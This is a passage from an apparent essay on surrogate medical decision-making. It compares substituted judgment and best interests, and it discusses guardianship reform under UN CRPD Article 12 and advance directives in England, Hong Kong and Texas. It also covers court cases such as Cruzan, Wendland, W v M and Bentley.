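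Liacos had claimed to find Joseph Saikewicz's own choice, though Saikewicz had never been able to make one. Schreiber thought it "naive to pretend" that a surrogate is exercising a patient's right to self-determination when there isn't adequate proof of what she wanted. He based the two lower tests on the state's power to protect people who cannot protect themselves.

Conroy's guardian had not met any of the tests. His testimony was enough evidence of her wishes for the second test but not for the first, and nobody had established whether she could feel pain. The trial judge had turned down evidence from a neurologist, who might have helped.

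Handler, another judge on the court, agreed with the first test but objected that the other two depended too heavily on pain. He argued that drugs can control pain in nearly every patient, and that doctors often cannot tell how much pain a patient feels. The tests would therefore keep many people on treatment that they would have hated for other reasons. Some dread dependence on others more than pain, or care more about privacy and bodily integrity than about living a little longer. Schreiber feared that a wider inquiry into quality of life would endanger isolated and disabled people. That fear is reasonable for patients with nobody to speak for them, but a test limited to pain and enjoyment still relies on a view about what makes life good.

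### Three theories of what is good for Ray

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists think a person's life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists think it goes well when she gets what she wants, even if she never finds out that she got it. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

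These theories can disagree about Ray, the man with dementia who pulls out his dialysis needles. Suppose his doctors offer three options:

- With heavy sedation, dialysis no longer frightens him, but he is drowsy all week. He is comfortable and hardly speaks.
- With light sedation, each session terrifies him and he stays upset for hours. On the days between, he sings with his family and holds his granddaughter's hand, although he does not know who she is.
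- If dialysis stops, he dies within a couple of weeks, and drugs keep him comfortable.

A hedonist adds up how each option feels. If the terror outweighs the singing, she picks heavy sedation, because mild comfort is better than no experience at all. An objective-list theorist could easily pick light sedation, because the singing and hand-holding keep Ray close to other people, which is good for him even if he also feels a lot of fear.

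A desire theorist first has to decide which desires count. Ray now wants no more needles. If only his present desires count, dialysis should stop, because heavy sedation would keep him from noticing the needles but would not give him what he wants. Years ago he wanted to put up with anything to see his grandchildren grow up. If that desire still counts, he should continue dialysis, probably with light sedation so that he can be awake with them.

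Dworkin's account of interests combines parts of these theories. Experiential interests are interests in things we do because we like the experience (Carter 2022, *Advance Directives*). Critical interests concern what makes a life genuinely better as a whole. Dworkin gives critical interests priority, so he could think it best for Ray to continue a treatment that feels terrible. He also thinks it best for Margo to die as she had asked, although she is happy. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replies that people with dementia may still value things as well as enjoy them. If Ray values singing with his family, it may be one of his critical interests.

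The theories also need some adjustment for patients like Ray. Philosophers usually develop them for adults with all their faculties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but some patients can no longer enjoy intellectual pleasures or form desires. Section 4 does not choose among the theories, so judges can consider feelings, wishes and relationships without first settling what well-being is. But they then have to weigh the singing against the fear without a theory of well-being to guide them.

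### Wishes that count but do not decide

Once a surrogate counts the patient's values as part of his good, best interests and substituted judgment often lead to the same decision. They differ most clearly when the patient would have chosen badly, because substituted judgment requires the surrogate to reproduce the bad choice. Ray, for example, always thought doctors were too gloomy, so a surrogate using substituted judgment must discount his prognosis as he would have done. A surrogate acting in his best interests uses the doctors' prognosis unchanged and asks how much of what he cared about he can still have.

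The two standards can also lead to different decisions when a person would put others first. Suppose a mother would have refused expensive care so that her children could inherit more. Substituted judgment requires her surrogate to refuse it too. Under the English act, her concern for her children counts, but the surrogate can refuse the care only after concluding that going without it is best for her.

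Hale wrote that James's wishes need not prevail, any more than a fully capable patient's must. The comparison works for James because his family thought he would want treatment, and no patient can order a doctor to provide it. It does not work for refusals, which bind doctors when a patient makes them with capacity. If the Jehovah's Witness had made a valid advance refusal, his English doctors could not give him blood. Without one, the certainty that he would refuse is a weighty consideration, but his doctors could in principle decide that other considerations outweigh it. Some advocates who rely on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities would not allow doctors to override him in this way.

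### Whose values decide

Critics of best interests object that the person deciding can pass off their own values as the patient's good. This nearly happened to James. An independent specialist first advised against continuing even his existing treatment, because he would never work as a musician again. Nobody had shown that James thought life pointless without music, even if he loved it more than almost anything. The specialist later withdrew the advice, and the trial judge gave the specialist's later opinion no extra weight.

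The doctors in Conroy's case disagreed in a similar way. Her own doctor wanted to keep the tube because she was a human being with a right to live. The guardian's expert would have removed it, with the family's consent, because he saw no possibility that she would regain any real thought. More medical knowledge might have narrowed their disagreement, but it could not have settled how much a life like hers was worth. In his opinion in *Matter of Conroy*, Handler openly describes best interests as values that society "will impute" to people who cannot express their own.

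Defenders reply that substituted judgment lets in the same values and makes them harder to see. Arden started with James's wishes, filled the gaps with those of a reasonable person, and then decided what a reasonable person would want. Gutheil and Appelbaum made a similar complaint, calling substituted judgment best interests in disguise. Others may be unable to check a relative's claim that the patient "would have refused", but if she says the treatment is too burdensome, they can ask how burdensome it is and how it would benefit him. In James's case, the lawyers agreed on nine considerations for and against treatment, so everyone could see what the judge was weighing, though not how much weight each consideration received.

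This reply is strong when there is little evidence of what the patient wanted, but weaker when there is a lot. If a man has refused a treatment for thirty years and explained why, a surrogate who must choose as he would have has much less room for her own opinions than one who may weigh his refusal against his welfare. That is a good reason to follow Schreiber in looking first for clear proof of the patient's wishes and, if there is none, admitting that the decision is about welfare.

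Schreiber also tried to limit the influence of the decider's values by restricting the lower tests to suffering and enjoyment. As Handler saw, this has a drawback. A woman who would have hated having strangers wash and turn her, but never told anyone, must stay on her feeding tube as long as she is not in pain.

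## Limits on guardians and the case for supported decision-making

Substituted judgment and best interests are standards for how a surrogate should decide. A court must first settle whether the person should have a surrogate, and for which decisions. Suppose Irene, who is 81 and has early dementia, lives alone and wants to stay in her house. She has fallen twice on the stairs and keeps forgetting to pay her bills. Her son asks a court to put him in charge of her affairs.

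Guardianship once depended mainly on the kind of person before the court. Hall (2015), in *Dementia, Decision-Making, and the Modern (Adult) Guardianship Paradigm*, traces it to a duty English kings had taken on by the late thirteenth century to look after the property of people who could not manage it. The Crown ran the estate of a "lunatic", who might recover, for that person's benefit, but kept the profits from the estate of a "fool", who had never been able to manage one and never would. The distinction faded over the centuries until an 1890 act abolished it and let courts rely on a doctor's written evidence instead of holding a full inquiry.

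### What a court must find first

In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities describes three tests that governments have used to take decisions away from people.

| Test | What triggers it | What it means for Irene |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A diagnosis | She loses the decision because she has dementia |
| Outcome | A choice that others think harmful | She loses it because she wants to live with steep stairs |
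| Functional | Poor ability to make this decision | She keeps it unless she cannot understand or weigh what is involved |

England and Wales use the functional test. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, Irene's son must rebut a presumption that she has capacity, and her unwise wish to keep the stairs is not enough to do so. He must also show that "all practicable steps to help" her decide have failed. If she can follow the bank's figures when a friend goes through them slowly, she can make the decision.

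Even if she cannot, her son does not get control of everything. Anyone acting for her must consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. If automatic payments would cover her bills, he does not need to run her accounts. The court must prefer to make a single decision itself rather than appoint a deputy, the English name for a guardian. If it does appoint one, it must keep the deputy's powers as narrow and brief as reasonably practicable. A deputy for Irene's bills would have no say over where she lives. If someone confined her in a care home, Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights would entitle her to have a court decide quickly whether that was lawful.

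How well these limits work depends on the people who apply them. Hall, writing about Canada, reports that medical evidence about capacity is almost always decisive and that lawyers and judges seldom question it. Many families also avoid the courts, because people can now appoint their own decision-makers in advance. That spares them a hearing, but it also means no judge reviews the arrangement.

### How much proof, and which mistake to risk

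A court may be certain that a patient lacks capacity and still not know what she would have wanted. It must then decide how strong the evidence of her wishes has to be before a surrogate may stop life support. In an ordinary civil case, a claim only has to be more likely true than not. The Florida judges in Terri Schiavo's case required "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard.

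Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash in Missouri left her in a persistent vegetative state in 1983. Her parents wanted her feeding tube removed. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. A trial judge thought this was enough, but Missouri's highest court required clear and convincing evidence and ruled that the parents lacked it. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution allowed Missouri to set this standard.

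Chief Justice Rehnquist argued that wrongly stopping treatment is worse than wrongly continuing it, because only the second mistake can be corrected. If doctors wrongly continue, the patient stays as she is, and new evidence or a medical advance may still put things right. Justice Brennan, dissenting, replied that both mistakes are irreversible from the patient's point of view. Nobody can undo years of treatment that she would have refused, or repair her family's memory of her.

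We can state the disagreement exactly. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the patient would have refused treatment. Let *S* be the harm of wrongly stopping and *C* the harm of wrongly continuing. Stopping has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*S*, and continuing has an expected harm of *pC*. Stopping is therefore better only when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *C*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly stopping is three times as bad, the threshold is three quarters. Now imagine 100 patients, each with a 70 percent chance of having wanted to refuse. Under the lower threshold doctors stop treating all of them, and about 30 die who would have wanted to live. Under the higher one, doctors treat them all, about 70 of them against what they would have chosen. (Courts don't put a number on "clear and convincing", so three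 quarters is only an illustration.)

Whether a sister, a judge or a computer estimates *p*, a better method would reduce both kinds of mistake but could not determine where a court should put the threshold.

After the ruling, friends of Cruzan who had not testified before came forward with more of her remarks. A Missouri judge found the evidence clear and convincing, doctors removed the tube, and she died in December 1990. Rehnquist had been right that new evidence could turn up. But by then doctors had kept her alive for nearly eight years, and if a patient's friends remember nothing useful, treatment the patient would not have wanted continues.

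Robert Wendland's case was harder because he was conscious. He crashed his truck in California in 1993 and came out of a long coma with severe brain damage. On his best days he could catch a ball and steer an electric wheelchair, but he could not speak. He answered some simple questions by pointing to "yes" or "no", but did not answer when a doctor asked whether he wanted to die. His wife Rose, his conservator (California's word for a guardian), refused to let doctors replace his feeding tube. His mother went to court to stop her.

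Rose and other relatives testified that Robert had said he would never want to live like a vegetable. In *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001), the California Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence that he would have refused treatment in his actual condition or that stopping it was in his best interests. Rose had proved neither. Robert's remarks did not establish what he would have wanted in his actual condition, because he was not in a vegetative state. The court accepted that a man like him might experience treatment as an unwelcome intrusion, but it reasoned, much as Rehnquist had, that doctors can reverse a decision to treat. Robert died of pneumonia shortly before the ruling.

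The court confined this rule to conscious patients who had left no formal instructions and had not chosen anyone to decide for them. Extra caution seems sensible in these cases, since a conscious patient may still have something to lose that he did not consider when he made his earlier remarks. But the rule also means that a man who would have hated such a life has to go on living it unless he described it precisely enough beforehand.

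### Article 12 and the argument for support

Presumptions, narrow powers and strict proof make it harder to put a guardian in charge. Many disability campaigners think nobody should be able to appoint one. The law professor Gerard Quinn has described traditional reform as "an ever more perfect and safeguarded process of loss".

Quinn helped draft the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which governments and disability organizations negotiated between 2002 and 2006. Under Article 12, disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life", and governments must give them access to the support they may need to use it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". Series and Nilsson (2018), in *Article 12 CRPD*, explain that the negotiators left it unclear whether the article abolishes guardianship. Governments that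 had no intention of abolishing it could therefore sign.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, reads Article 12 as requiring states to abolish guardianship. It separates legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and act on them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is the Committee's term for decision-making skill. Skills vary from person to person, but in the Committee's view everyone has legal capacity simply because they are human. Governments used to deny legal capacity to married women and ethnic minorities, and they still deny it to many disabled people. The Committee holds that if someone finds a decision difficult, the state should help her make it rather than give it to someone else.

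The Committee rejects even the functional test. It says that officials apply the test to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the test relies on the presumption that someone can accurately assess what goes on inside a human mind.

The charge of discrimination has some force. The English test requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so a man who has neither may sign a mortgage he cannot understand, while Irene, who understands it no worse, may lose that right. A legislature could remove this inequality by dropping the impairment requirement. But most people who failed a neutral test would probably still be disabled, and the Committee also condemns rules that discriminate in their effects.

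Doubts about whether we can know what another person wants are a weaker argument for abolition, because anyone who helps Irene express her wishes also has to judge what she wants. If these judgments are unreliable, that is a reason to demand strong evidence before overriding her, as the California court did for Wendland, but it is not clear why it would be a reason to have no test at all.

### What support involves

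Support can be as ordinary as a bank explaining an account in plain language or a friend interpreting gestures that strangers don't understand. The Committee wants support to cost little or nothing and to be available without an assessment of capacity. The person must be free to refuse it or change supporters, and outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who does not follow her wishes. In Irene's case, a neighbor might sort her letters with her and a volunteer might call every morning. The Committee recognizes a "right to take risks and make mistakes", which would cover her decision to stay in the house even if she falls again.

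Good support gives Irene information and time to reflect, two of the conditions that idealized preferences assume. But Irene does the reflecting herself, and she can ignore what she hears.

Sometimes even great effort does not reveal what a person wants. For adults, the Committee then requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" in place of best interests. This is very close to substituted judgment, but it applies only after serious attempts to communicate, and there is no best interests standard to fall back on. It does not settle which version of the person to consult. Ray used to say he would put up with any treatment and now pulls out his dialysis needles, and both are expressions of his will.

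In 2014, *General comment No. 1* of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defined substitute decision-making by three features: the law takes away someone's legal capacity, others can appoint a decision-maker against her will, "and" that person follows her objective best interests. Under that wording, a guardian who always did what Irene would have wanted might have escaped criticism. In 2018 the Committee corrected "and" to "or", so appointing her son against her will is now enough to count as substitute decision-making, however faithfully he follows her wishes. The Committee's objection would also apply to a machine that predicted Irene's choices perfectly and acted on them without asking her.

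### Three hard cases

A woman in a deep coma cannot make decisions, however much support she has. The Committee tells governments not to let substitute decision-makers consent to treatment for disabled people. Taken literally, that could stop anyone from approving an operation she needs. Someone therefore has to apply the best interpretation rule, and critics can fairly say that whoever interprets her wishes is still a surrogate. Defenders can answer that she keeps her legal capacity, so the interpreter gains no general power over her and must give way as soon as she can communicate. They can also say that the Committee objects to appointments that can be made against a person's will, and she has expressed no will about this appointment.

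That answer works if people know how she lived and what she cared about. If she is a stranger with no papers, there is nothing to interpret, and any decision will rest on what most people want or on what would be good for her. The Committee still accepts best interests as a primary consideration for children. The Committee would be more candid if it accepted best interests for her too, as Schreiber did for patients whose wishes nobody could establish.

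A conflict between a person's lasting will and her present preferences is harder still. Suppose Irene always said she would move to a care home before she became a burden on her son, but now shouts at anyone who mentions it. The Committee encourages people to plan ahead and lets them choose when a directive takes effect, but it doesn't explain what to do if Irene can communicate well and rejects her own plan. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed that "will" should mean a person's deeply held commitments and "preferences" her present inclinations, and that her will should usually take priority. But someone would have to decide which of Irene's statements expresses her deeper commitments, and that person would have much the same power as a capacity assessor, a role the Committee wants to abolish.

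Hall suggests that dementia is difficult for supported decision-making because the practice developed among people with developmental disabilities. They have no earlier competent self for others to reconstruct, so supporters can concentrate on the person as they are now. Irene does have an earlier self, and she is becoming less like it. According to Series and Nilsson, people with dementia may be the largest group affected by Article 12 in rich countries, but they seem to have had little part in the negotiations. Series and Nilsson also report that some disability organizations and psychiatric patients want to keep functional tests.

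Supporters can also exert pressure. Suppose the neighbor who sorts Irene's letters persuades her to sign over the house. The neighbor may do this without any of the signs the Committee looks for, which are fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation. She chooses which letters to read aloud and which worries to mention, and after a year of her company Irene may sincerely want her to have the house. A guardian who gave away the house would at least have to do it in his own name, where a court could see it, but when a supporter persuades Irene, only Irene's signature appears on the transfer.

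Defenders reply that guardians put pressure on people too, and have more power to do it. Courts can already cancel a gift obtained through undue influence, which deals with the person who applied the pressure and leaves Irene's rights alone. This is a good reply about the house, which a court can give back, but a weaker one about an operation, which it cannot undo.

### Recent reforms

Series and Nilsson found in 2018 that no country had completely abolished substitute decision-making. Colombia came close in 2019, when Law 1996 ended guardianship for disabled adults and adopted the best interpretation standard, which draws on a person's life history, earlier statements and what people she trusts know about her. A judge can still, at another person's request, assign support to someone who has no means of expressing her will.

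Germany's more cautious 2021 reform kept court-appointed guardians but required them to follow the adult's wishes unless this would put her in serious danger that she cannot recognize. The Committee criticized the law in 2023 because it "does not eliminate all forms of substitute decision-making", according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance.

The United Kingdom has changed the legal effect a person's wishes can have even if she lacks capacity. Its Supreme Court ruled in *Cheshire West* in 2014 that people are confined if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lawyers took this to mean that anyone who lacked the capacity to agree to such arrangements was deprived of liberty, even if she was happy, so somebody independent had to review her case. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise the official code of practice so that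 such people could consent through their current wishes and feelings.

On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), unanimously allowed the change and overruled *Cheshire West*. A person without capacity may now give "valid consent" to confinement if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. Where there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers point out that the case decided no individual's rights, so nobody can appeal it to the European Court of Human Rights.

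The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland welcomed the ruling. It had argued that ignoring an adult's wishes because she cannot make the final decision creates an arbitrary barrier to including her. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

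Both reactions make sense. Suppose Irene lives in a care home that she is not allowed to leave on her own. If she seems content, the court's approach respects her contentment, but it may remove the independent review that could have found a better arrangement. If she keeps trying to leave, she will probably get the review, but the reviewers may still decide that she must stay. Her wishes therefore affect who checks on her carers much more than where she lives, although Article 12 was supposed to give them more power than that.

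Much will depend on how staff judge whether she is content. The government published guidance two weeks later, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), telling them that compliance does not automatically mean consent. They should look for sedation, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and a wish not to be a burden, and they may need several visits to find out what someone wants. The advice is sound, but some of the staff following it will work for the home that keeps her in.

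### Digital tools that help people choose

Many of these disputes arise because nobody asked the person early enough. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when they face important decisions. Other researchers hope to help such patients with patient preference predictors, which estimate what a patient would have chosen. Funer and Hempeler do not oppose these predictors, but they want at least as much effort to go into software that helps people make and record their own choices while they can.

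They argue partly that an explicit choice shows directly what a patient wanted, while a prediction infers it from patterns in data. But their main reason would apply even if predictions were perfect. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they hold that an advance directive is an act of self-determination as well as evidence of a preference. By writing one, a patient authorizes others to treat her in a certain way. A prediction lacks that authorization, even if it gives the same answer.

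Some tools already do some of this. *PREPARE for Your Care*, a website, helps people explore their values, talk to their families and doctors, and write down what they want. The app DiAD simulates future states of health so that users can say how they would feel about living in them. Other programs prompt doctors to start the conversation, or store directives where a hospital can find them. Language models could rewrite medical information at a level the reader can follow, which might allow some people with mild dementia to decide for themselves. In England, that could count as one of the practicable steps that others must try before declaring a person unable to make a decision.

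Funer and Hempeler would also use prediction to start a conversation. A program might tell Irene what percentage of people like her would want resuscitation if the chance of leaving hospital alive were above 30 percent. She could then accept, reject or change the suggestion. This is better than acting on the prediction without her, but it can also influence her. Someone who has never thought about resuscitation may adopt the majority's answer because it is the first one she hears. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that such systems could nudge users, oversimplify hard choices or invent medical facts.

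Web-based planning programs have improved people's knowledge and led more of them to document their wishes, but many planning schemes have had low uptake and prompted only shallow reflection, and a review of American apps found them limited in quality and scope. Software can also do little about people's reluctance to talk about death. Some patients will always arrive at the hospital unconscious without having recorded anything, and Funer and Hempeler accept that a prediction may be useful for them.

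## Advance directives in law, and what happens when the present person resists

Suppose Irene uses one of these planning programs while she still has capacity. She records that she does not want antibiotics for a life-threatening infection once she can no longer recognize her son. Four years later she does not recognize him, but she enjoys custard and the radio. She has just caught pneumonia. Her doctors' legal duty depends on where she lives, how she wrote the refusal down and, in some places, how she behaves when a nurse brings the drip.

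### Instructions, proxies, refusals and requests

If Irene leaves an instruction, she makes the decision herself, but before she knows which illness she will have. A proxy can listen to the doctors and respond to facts she never imagined, though he may misjudge what she wanted or be unable to bring himself to carry it out. Many people both leave an instruction and appoint a proxy, so the law needs a rule for conflicts. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives priority to the later choice. If Irene signs her refusal in March and in June gives her son legal power to accept or refuse the same treatment, he decides. If she appointed him before signing the refusal, the refusal stands.

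Refusals have more legal force than requests. A doctor who treats a capable patient against her will commits battery, and a valid advance refusal still protects her after she loses capacity. If Irene had instead asked for every drug available, her English doctors would only have to weigh that request with everything else that bears on her best interests. In the few places that accept an advance request for assisted dying, the request permits a doctor to do something that would otherwise be a crime.

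### When a refusal binds

The English High Court held in 2003, in a case about a blood transfusion, that a competent adult's advance refusal stays binding after she loses capacity. Sections 24 to 26 of the Act broadly put such rulings into statute, according to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005). A doctor who is holding Irene's document has to answer these questions:

1. Was she at least 18, and did she have capacity, when she made it?
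2. Does it specify this treatment? Everyday language is good enough.
3. Since refusing could kill her, does it state that it applies even if her life is at risk? Did she sign it in front of a witness, who also signed?
4. Has she since withdrawn it while she had capacity, given a proxy power over the same treatment, or done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision?
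5. Does she now lack capacity for this decision, and do the circumstances she described exist?
6. Are there reasonable grounds to believe that she failed to anticipate something that would have affected her decision?

If the refusal passes, it has the same effect as if Irene had made it today, with capacity. Nobody then asks what is best for her, or what she would choose if she were briefly lucid.

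When doctors are in doubt, the Act protects them more if they treat than if they withhold treatment. A doctor who treats Irene is liable only if the doctor was satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal existed. To withhold treatment without risking liability, the doctor must reasonably believe that such a refusal exists. If the dispute goes to court, doctors may keep Irene alive until the judge decides.

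Irene's contentment could give her doctors two arguments against following her refusal. If she wrote only about no longer recognizing her son, they might argue that she never anticipated being happy. If she added "even if I seem happy", that argument fails. They might also argue that she has acted inconsistently with her refusal, for example by holding out her arm for the drip. Under the Act, she needs capacity to withdraw her decision, but the clause about inconsistent behavior does not mention capacity, which leaves room for this argument. But it is a weak argument, because someone who holds out her arm to a friendly nurse need not be rejecting a decision she has forgotten making. As the Act is worded, a carefully drafted refusal would probably bind Irene's doctors however cheerful she was.

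### Who can take it back

Hong Kong relied on judge-made law for advance directives until a statute took effect on 31 July 2026. The Hong Kong government's *Advance Decision on Life-sustaining Treatment Ordinance comes into effect today* gives the statute's motto as "cautious making, easy revoking". To make a directive, Irene would need two witnesses who, as far as they know, have no interest in her death. One must be a doctor who explains the consequences of following each instruction. She could revoke the directive by telling someone, putting the revocation in writing or destroying the document.

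However, she can revoke her directive only while she has capacity, according to the Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Advance Decision on Life-sustaining Treatment Ordinance (Commencement) Notice* (2026). The directive applies only after she loses capacity, so she can revoke it easily until it applies, but not after.

Hong Kong avoids most conflicts with contented patients through its model forms, which offer three conditions under which a directive can apply: terminal illness, a persistent vegetative state or irreversible coma, and another end-stage, irreversible, life-limiting condition. Irene would not meet any of them until her dementia was much worse. She also could not use a directive to refuse basic or palliative care. In an emergency, rescuers follow the motto "if in doubt, save lives first" and do not have to search her for a directive.

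The law came as advance directives were becoming more common. Patients in Hong Kong's public hospitals made 325 in 2013 and 2,070 in 2025.

Under the Texas Advance Directives Act, by contrast, Irene could revoke her directive whatever her mental state, by saying so or by tearing it up, and her current wishes would override the directive.

| | England and Wales | Hong Kong | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
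| Witnesses for a refusal of life-sustaining treatment | One | Two, including a doctor | Two, or a notary |
| When it applies | In whatever circumstances she describes | In the three conditions on the model forms | When a doctor certifies a terminal or irreversible condition |
| Who can revoke it | Only someone with capacity | Only someone with capacity | Anyone, whatever her mental state |

Under the Texas rule, no patient who asks to live is allowed to die because of an earlier directive. But if Irene foresaw that, once confused, she would accept any treatment a kind person offered, and she wanted to be allowed to die anyway, Texas law would give her no reliable way to arrange it. English law would, but under it a patient with dementia who begs for antibiotics can get them only if a doctor or judge finds a flaw in her directive.

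### Binding yourself against a refusal you foresee

Some psychiatric patients want an even stronger rule than the English one. Suppose Nina has bipolar disorder. When she is manic, she stops sleeping, gives away her savings, and refuses to go to hospital because she feels better than ever. Afterward she is horrified. While she is well, she signs an instruction for doctors to admit and medicate her, whatever she says at the time, if she goes three nights without sleep and starts emptying her bank account.

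This is a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract. In Greek myth, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore his pleas to be untied.

Nina's directive has a stronger claim to authority than Irene's. Nina's later refusal is poor evidence that she has changed her mind, because she predicted it and explained why others should disregard it. She has been manic before, so she knows what she is deciding about. She will also recover, and if she thinks the doctors were wrong to treat her, she can revoke the directive before the next episode. Irene had never experienced severe dementia when she signed her refusal, and she will not recover to review it.

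The directive would help Nina most in the first days, before the money is gone, but she may then still be able to understand and weigh what doctors tell her. If they wait until she clearly lacks capacity, they may be too late, but if they act while she still has it, they override a competent refusal and need to explain why her decision in March should prevail over her objection in June. Defenders can say that her reasons already come from the illness, even though she reasons well from them. But some people value what they do and feel when they are high, and a directive Nina signed soon after a frightening episode may express what her family and doctors wanted from her.

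Under English law, Nina's advance request for admission would not bind anyone, because an advance decision can only refuse treatment. An advance decision also would not apply while she had capacity. Doctors can sometimes detain her under the Mental Health Act 1983, whether or not she asked them to. That act also makes an exception to the right to refuse treatment in advance (Alzheimer's Society, *Advance decisions and dementia*). In 2019 Gareth Owen and colleagues proposed adding advance decision-making to mental health legislation (Mental Health Law Online, *Advance decision*). The American uniform act of 2023 already lets people write mental health instructions, like Nina's, that they cannot revoke during the kind of episode the instructions describe.

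### M's remarks about dependence

Many people never write down their wishes about medical care, and then a court has to decide how much weight to give what they said in conversation. M, whose name the court kept secret, was 43 when a brain infection put her in a coma in February 2003. Doctors diagnosed a vegetative state, and in 2007 her family asked a court to let them stop feeding her through a tube. While preparing the case, experts discovered that she was minimally conscious, meaning she was sometimes aware of herself and her surroundings. She felt pain, though not constantly, and seemed to enjoy music and massage. She might live another ten years.

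M's sister and partner were sure she would not have wanted this life. She had been very independent, and had said she did not want to end up in a care home or depend on others. Her carers described her life much more positively. The Official Solicitor, who represented M, argued that the court should not weigh the life of a stable, minimally conscious patient, because it was not entitled to judge what someone else's life was worth.

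In *Re M (Adult Patient)* (2011), which lawyers usually call *W v M*, Mr Justice Baker of the Court of Protection refused a family's request to stop tube feeding M. No English court had previously considered such a request for someone in her condition. Baker gave substantial weight to preserving life, and found that M had some good experiences and that a program of stimulation could give her more. A formal advance decision would have bound him, but he did not give M's earlier remarks substantial weight because they were informal and "not specifically addressed to the question I have to decide".

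So M's wishes would have settled the case if she had signed a witnessed directive refusing the tube, but they hardly counted because she had not. This difference is easy to defend if a directive is an exercise of authority, as Funer and Hempeler hold, because M never exercised hers. But her remarks, reported by the two people who knew her best, were still evidence of what she valued, even without a signed directive. 39 Essex Chambers' summary, *W v M* (2011), notes that judges give considerably more attention to such views in any other kind of case.

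English judges have since moved toward the position M's family took, beginning with Hale's ruling in David James's case. In 2016 another judge of the Court of Protection, Mr Justice Charles, allowed doctors to stop tube-feeding Paul Briggs, a minimally conscious police officer, because he was satisfied that Briggs would have refused it. A judge might well decide M's case the other way today.

### A spoon at Margaret Bentley's lips

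Margaret Bentley had been a nurse and had seen what advanced Alzheimer's disease did to patients. In 1991 she signed a statement, with two witnesses, asking others to let her die if she had no reasonable hope of recovering from extreme disability. It included the words "no nourishment or liquids" and asked for euthanasia if she could no longer recognize her family. She had Alzheimer's by 1999. By 2013 she was living in a care home in British Columbia, where she spent most of her time slumped in a chair or in bed with her eyes closed. She had not spoken since 2010.

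Staff fed her by placing a spoon or glass on her lower lip. They gave her the food or drink if she opened her mouth, and stopped if she kept it closed after a couple of tries. Her husband and daughter asked a court to forbid this, knowing that she would die within a few weeks without it.

The trial judge ruled against Bentley's family in 2014. He found that she was capable of deciding whether to eat, and that she consented by opening her mouth. The law presumed that she had capacity, and her family had not shown that she was swallowing only by reflex. He thought it significant that she preferred some flavors and ate different amounts at different times.

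He added that the family would have lost even if she had lacked capacity. Her statement did not meet the province's formal requirements, and its wording was unclear. The line about nourishment came after a request not to be kept alive by "artificial means" or "heroic measures", so she might have been thinking only of feeding tubes. A second statement, which her husband found in 2011, refused tube feeding but did not ask anyone to stop ordinary food and drink. Directives in British Columbia also cover only health care, and the judge classed spoon-feeding as personal care and said that withdrawing it would be neglect.

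On appeal, the family argued only that touching Bentley's lips with a spoon was battery. In *Bentley v. Maplewood Seniors Care Society* (2015), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia disagreed. Justice Newbury wrote that Bentley's consent came from what she did in the present. Newbury added that courts would try to carry out a patient's wishes in the "here and now", "even in the face of prior directives, whether clear or ...". Bentley died in November 2016, according to Toujours Vivant-Not Dead Yet's *Bentley Case Summary*.

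The finding that Bentley had capacity is hard to accept. To decide whether to go on eating, in the sense that matters for a directive, she would have needed some idea that food was keeping her alive. Having favorite flavors and turning away when full don't show that she had this idea, since a baby does both. The judge started from the presumption of capacity, which exists to stop others from taking decisions away from people, and used it to credit her with a decision she probably could not make.

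Her behavior was still relevant, because it suggested that eating did not distress her. Newbury also wrote that it is a grave thing to ask carers to stand by while a patient starves. Both points are good reasons to be reluctant to stop spoon-feeding Bentley, but they concern her welfare and what we can reasonably ask of her carers, and do not show that she chose to live.

Since neither of Bentley's statements was legally effective, Newbury did not need to decide what would happen to a clear and valid directive, and her remark about one carries less authority than her ruling. The trial judge raised a broader doubt about whether the legislature meant to let anyone refuse life-preserving personal care for an incapable adult, whether based on the adult's earlier wishes or through a proxy. Newbury advised people to get legal advice about what their documents can achieve. If the trial judge was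 right, a good lawyer would have told Bentley that no document could prevent her caregivers from spoon-feeding her.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

Bentley's carers stopped feeding her when she closed her mouth, but in 2016 a Dutch nursing home doctor went ahead with euthanasia although her patient may have been resisting. The patient was 74 and had severe dementia. She had written that she wanted euthanasia if dementia put her in a nursing home, but also that she wanted it when she thought the time was right, and by 2016 she could no longer make that judgment. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. During the procedure the woman moved to get up, and relatives held her while the doctor finished. Buijsen (2022) notes in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* that lawyers call this the Dormicum case, after the sedative.

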